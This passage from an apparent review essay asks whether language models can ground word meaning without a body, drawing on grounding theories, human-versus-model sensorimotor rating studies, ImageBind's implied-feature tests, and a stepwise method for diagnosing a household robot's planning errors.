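The tunnel question is partly about missing information. A reader given the widths and heights of the car and the tunnel can answer without seeing either, much as Warren's ratio can be used to tell whether a person can climb a step. The frisbee question is about general knowledge, and a learner that can throw plates can test its guess. But people can also write down what happened when they threw plates, so it isn't clear that a learner needs an arm to answer the question.

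The psychologist Arthur Glenberg holds that people understand many sentences by simulating the actions in them with the same systems they use to perceive and move. Millhouse and colleagues summarise a talk in which Glenberg and Cameron Jones used sentences about fanning a fire. A reader who imagines waving a newspaper and then a rock finds that only the newspaper would move the air. An audience member objected that people can also tell what would happen if the Moon fell into the Sun, although nobody can interact with either. Glenberg suggested that people reason by analogy with familiar events, such as ice melting in a hot drink. This weakens his case against language models somewhat, because a model could draw the same analogy from written descriptions of ice.

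Experiments support the idea that people simulate what they read. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (Jones, Bergen and Trott, 2024) describes a task in which people read a sentence such as "He hammered the nail into the wall" and then say whether a pictured object was mentioned in it. People respond faster or more accurately when the picture matches what the sentence implies, in this case a horizontal nail. But the simulation could be a by-product of understanding. A reader might work out that the nail is horizontal without any imagery and only then picture it.

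Lake and Murphy, in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2021), put more weight on goals. They think a word points to a concept, which is tied to perception, action and everything else a person knows. If someone at dinner says "That knife is dirty", a listener may fetch a clean one, although nobody asked for it. When Marjorie says she can't come to a reception because of Fred, and explains that Fred is her dog, Todd can work out that the dog needs feeding and letting out. Lake and Murphy accept that language models are good at judging which words have similar meanings, but argue that the models tie words too weakly to people's desires, goals and beliefs. The car-wash question has the same structure as Marjorie's remark, because the person answering has to work out what the goal of washing a car requires.

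### What text might supply

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue instead that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. On this view, part of the meaning of "fridge" is that fridges are cold, hold food, have doors and need electricity. A model can learn such relations from text. Harnad's dictionary consists entirely of relations between words, so he could answer that Piantadosi and Hill have described the problem without solving it.

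Their view is easier to defend for abstract words, which often have no object to point at. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, cites an estimate by Gary Lupyan and Bodo Winter that a five-word utterance has a 95% chance of including a word at least as abstract as "freedom". But a household plan is mostly about concrete objects such as cups and doors, so this argument is weaker evidence that text is enough for an agent in a kitchen.

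*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes at least five senses of "grounding" in these debates. *Sensorimotor grounding* ties a word to perception and movement. *Referential grounding* connects a system's internal states to the things they are about, and the paper argues that Harnad's symbol grounding problem concerns only this second sense. Language models compute with lists of numbers rather than symbols, but the same question arises about what those numbers refer to.

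They answer that some models do have referential grounding, particularly those trained on people's judgments of their answers. Roughly, the world affects which answers people prefer, and those preferences shape the model. They conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding. However, they explicitly leave open whether the models understand anything. A model's word "fridge" could refer to fridges even if the model regularly left out the step of opening them. The model's connection to the world is also likely to be weak for physical plans, since people who rate written plans rarely carry them out.

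Research on people born blind helps show how much anyone can learn without a particular sense. Trott describes a 2021 study by Judy Kim and colleagues, who asked blind and sighted people for the usual colour of various things and how likely two of them were to have the same colour. Sighted people agreed with each other more about the usual colours than blind people did. The two groups were equally good at judging how likely two things were to match, and both said that two fire engines were more likely to match than two pairs of trousers. Some blind participants said that polar bears are black to absorb heat, while most sighted participants said that white fur hides them in snow. The blind participants had a sensible theory of why animals have colours, but some didn't know that polar bears are white.

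Kim and colleagues' study of blind people shows that people can learn a lot about colour through language, without sight. It doesn't show that they could do so without a body, because blind people can still touch, move and talk with others. Kim and colleagues also think that people fit what they hear into theories about causes, while programs that analyse text do not. That contrast was reasonable for the programs available at the time, but newer models can also explain their answers in terms of causes.

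In *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023), the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick argues that a lack of grounding doesn't automatically rule out language models as models of the mind, because researchers still disagree about how much grounding matters for people. The useful question is whether systems with and without grounding differ in measurable ways.

### Comparing models' concepts with people's

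*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with people on about 4,400 words. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. The models rated each word on 18 scales that thousands of people had already used, such as how exciting the word is or how much a person experiences the thing it names, such as a flower, by smelling it.

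People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers asked whether a model's ratings resembled one person's less than another person's did. With four models, each scale gave four comparisons:

| Scales | Example | Comparisons in which the model did no worse than another person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor (7) | How exciting or calming is the word? | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory (6) | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 of 24 |
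| Motor (5) | How much do you experience it with your torso? | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 had all six of the successes on sensory and motor scales. It resembled people on touch and on actions of the hand and arm, which are the actions household plans mostly need. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports the correlations with people's average ratings, where 1 means the model ranked the words in the same order. GPT-4 scored above 0.90 on whether words are good or bad and 0.58 on actions of the foot and leg.

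Training on images may explain some of GPT-4's lead. Its advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely related to vision, and how closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in that advantage. The figure was 26% for Gemini's advantage over PaLM. But the models in each pair differ in more than image training, and the companies publish little about how they trained them, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of images.

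Xu and colleagues offer two explanations that fit the motor results. People may rarely write about how their bodies move, or they may need to move to form these concepts. The ratings measure association rather than competence, so a model could misjudge how much people associate "flower" with the torso and still know how to put flowers in a vase.

A model can also have such information without using it as people do. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 models on abstract concepts. The models could recover a concept's sensory and emotional aspects when asked about them directly, but used these aspects differently from people when freely listing the concept's properties.

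Jones, Bergen and Trott tested whether models trained on images make the inferences that people make about the nail. Their main model, ImageBind, turns sentences, pictures and sounds into embeddings. If it had inferred what a sentence implies, the sentence's embedding should be closer to the matching picture or sound than to the other one:

| Implied feature | Pair of sentences | Did ImageBind favour the match? |
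|---|---|---|
| Shape | An eagle in the nest, or in the sky | Yes |
| Colour | Coffee always with milk, or never | Yes |
| Orientation | A bat held high, or swung at a ball | No |
| Apparent size | A bottle in your fridge, or at the end of the counter | No |
| Volume | A baby crying in the next crib, or down the hall | No |

Orientation and distance matter a great deal when a robot has to grasp a bat or reach a bottle. But the evidence for a general weakness is limited. The test used 60 sets of sentences and pictures for shape but only 24 for orientation, and ImageBind is much smaller than the models that plan for robots. The test also measures how close embeddings are to each other, so it cannot show what a model would answer if asked which way the bat was pointing.

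### How each view fits the errors

None of these writers set out to predict errors in household plans, but their views suggest different expectations:

| Evidence | If text cannot supply meaning | If text supplies much of it |
|---|---|---|
| New uses for objects | Failure outside familiar uses | Success if people have described the relevant properties |
| Physical facts that matter to a task | Unreliable knowledge of the facts | Knowledge of the facts, and use of them |
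| Long plans | Errors mainly about the agent's body | Errors wherever many facts change |
| Added images | Broad improvement | Improvement where the text left something out |

GPT-4o's success at finding *new uses for objects* is the hardest evidence for the doubters to explain. It did nearly as well as people at replacing a missing tool, a task much like making a weapon from sticks. The failure with the ruler and the cucumber fits Glenberg's view, but would also fit the other view if people seldom write about cutting with blunt edges. Because GPT-4o had trained on images, its success shows what a model can do without a body, but not what text alone can teach.

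*Physical facts that matter to a task* fit neither column well. Some models gave the relevant fact correctly when asked about it separately, but their plans didn't take it into account. Lake and Murphy's explanation fits these cases best, because the model does not connect the fact with the person's goal. But the weakness does not seem to follow from lacking a body, because some models answered questions like the car-wash one without mistakes, and some people would have made the mistake of walking.

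Keeping track of a plan depends more on an accurate record than on meaning. *Long plans* might seem to favour the doubters, since a person holding milk can feel it and a language model can't, and errors about the body were the most common kind in the SIMMER kitchen. But a person at a desk writing 26 steps for a one-handed robot wouldn't be holding the milk either, and a conventional solver keeps a perfect record of the gripper although nobody thinks it understands milk.

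Adding images helped GPT-4o steer towards objects but not plan ordinary chores. Bisk and colleagues say that a task does not test perception if a learner can succeed without perceiving anything. By that rule, the chores did not test perception. They also say that a task does not test embodiment if someone could list every possible action and its consequences. That excludes nearly all the simulated kitchens, because their rules are such a list, so failures there cannot show what a body would have contributed.

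The doubters' best evidence is that people seemed to use written descriptions of photographed places better than models did. Both had the same information about the scene, so the difference must come from what each brought to the text. Years of walking through rooms and sitting on things are a plausible source, but the experiment measured how closely answers resembled people's, not how often they were wrong.

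### Telling the gaps apart

An engineer could use the fork in the microwave to find out which gap caused an error:

1. Add the fork to the description. If the robot now removes it, information about the scene was missing.
2. If the robot still heats the fork, ask the model separately whether metal is safe in a microwave. If it answers wrongly, knowledge was missing.
3. If it answers correctly, the model had both the information and the knowledge and did not use them.

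Step 1 can mislead because mentioning the fork also draws attention to it. A model might fail to account for the fork in a photograph but account for it when a sentence mentions it.

This procedure cannot show that the word "fork" has no meaning for the model. Bender and Koller could say that a model that passes every step has only learned which words go together, while Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that a model still refers to forks even if it fails every step. The dispute matters for whether we should describe a model as understanding its instructions, but engineers can mostly leave it open when deciding how to prevent an error.

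Bodily experience probably matters most where an agent lacks knowledge, particularly of things people feel but rarely describe, such as how hard to press a blunt edge into a cucumber. Some of this knowledge may still reach a model through text. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, further training on some of people's sensory and motor ratings substantially improved a model's own ratings. A rating of how much the legs contribute to "dance" is far simpler than what a dancer knows, so the result doesn't show how much of that knowledge people could write down.
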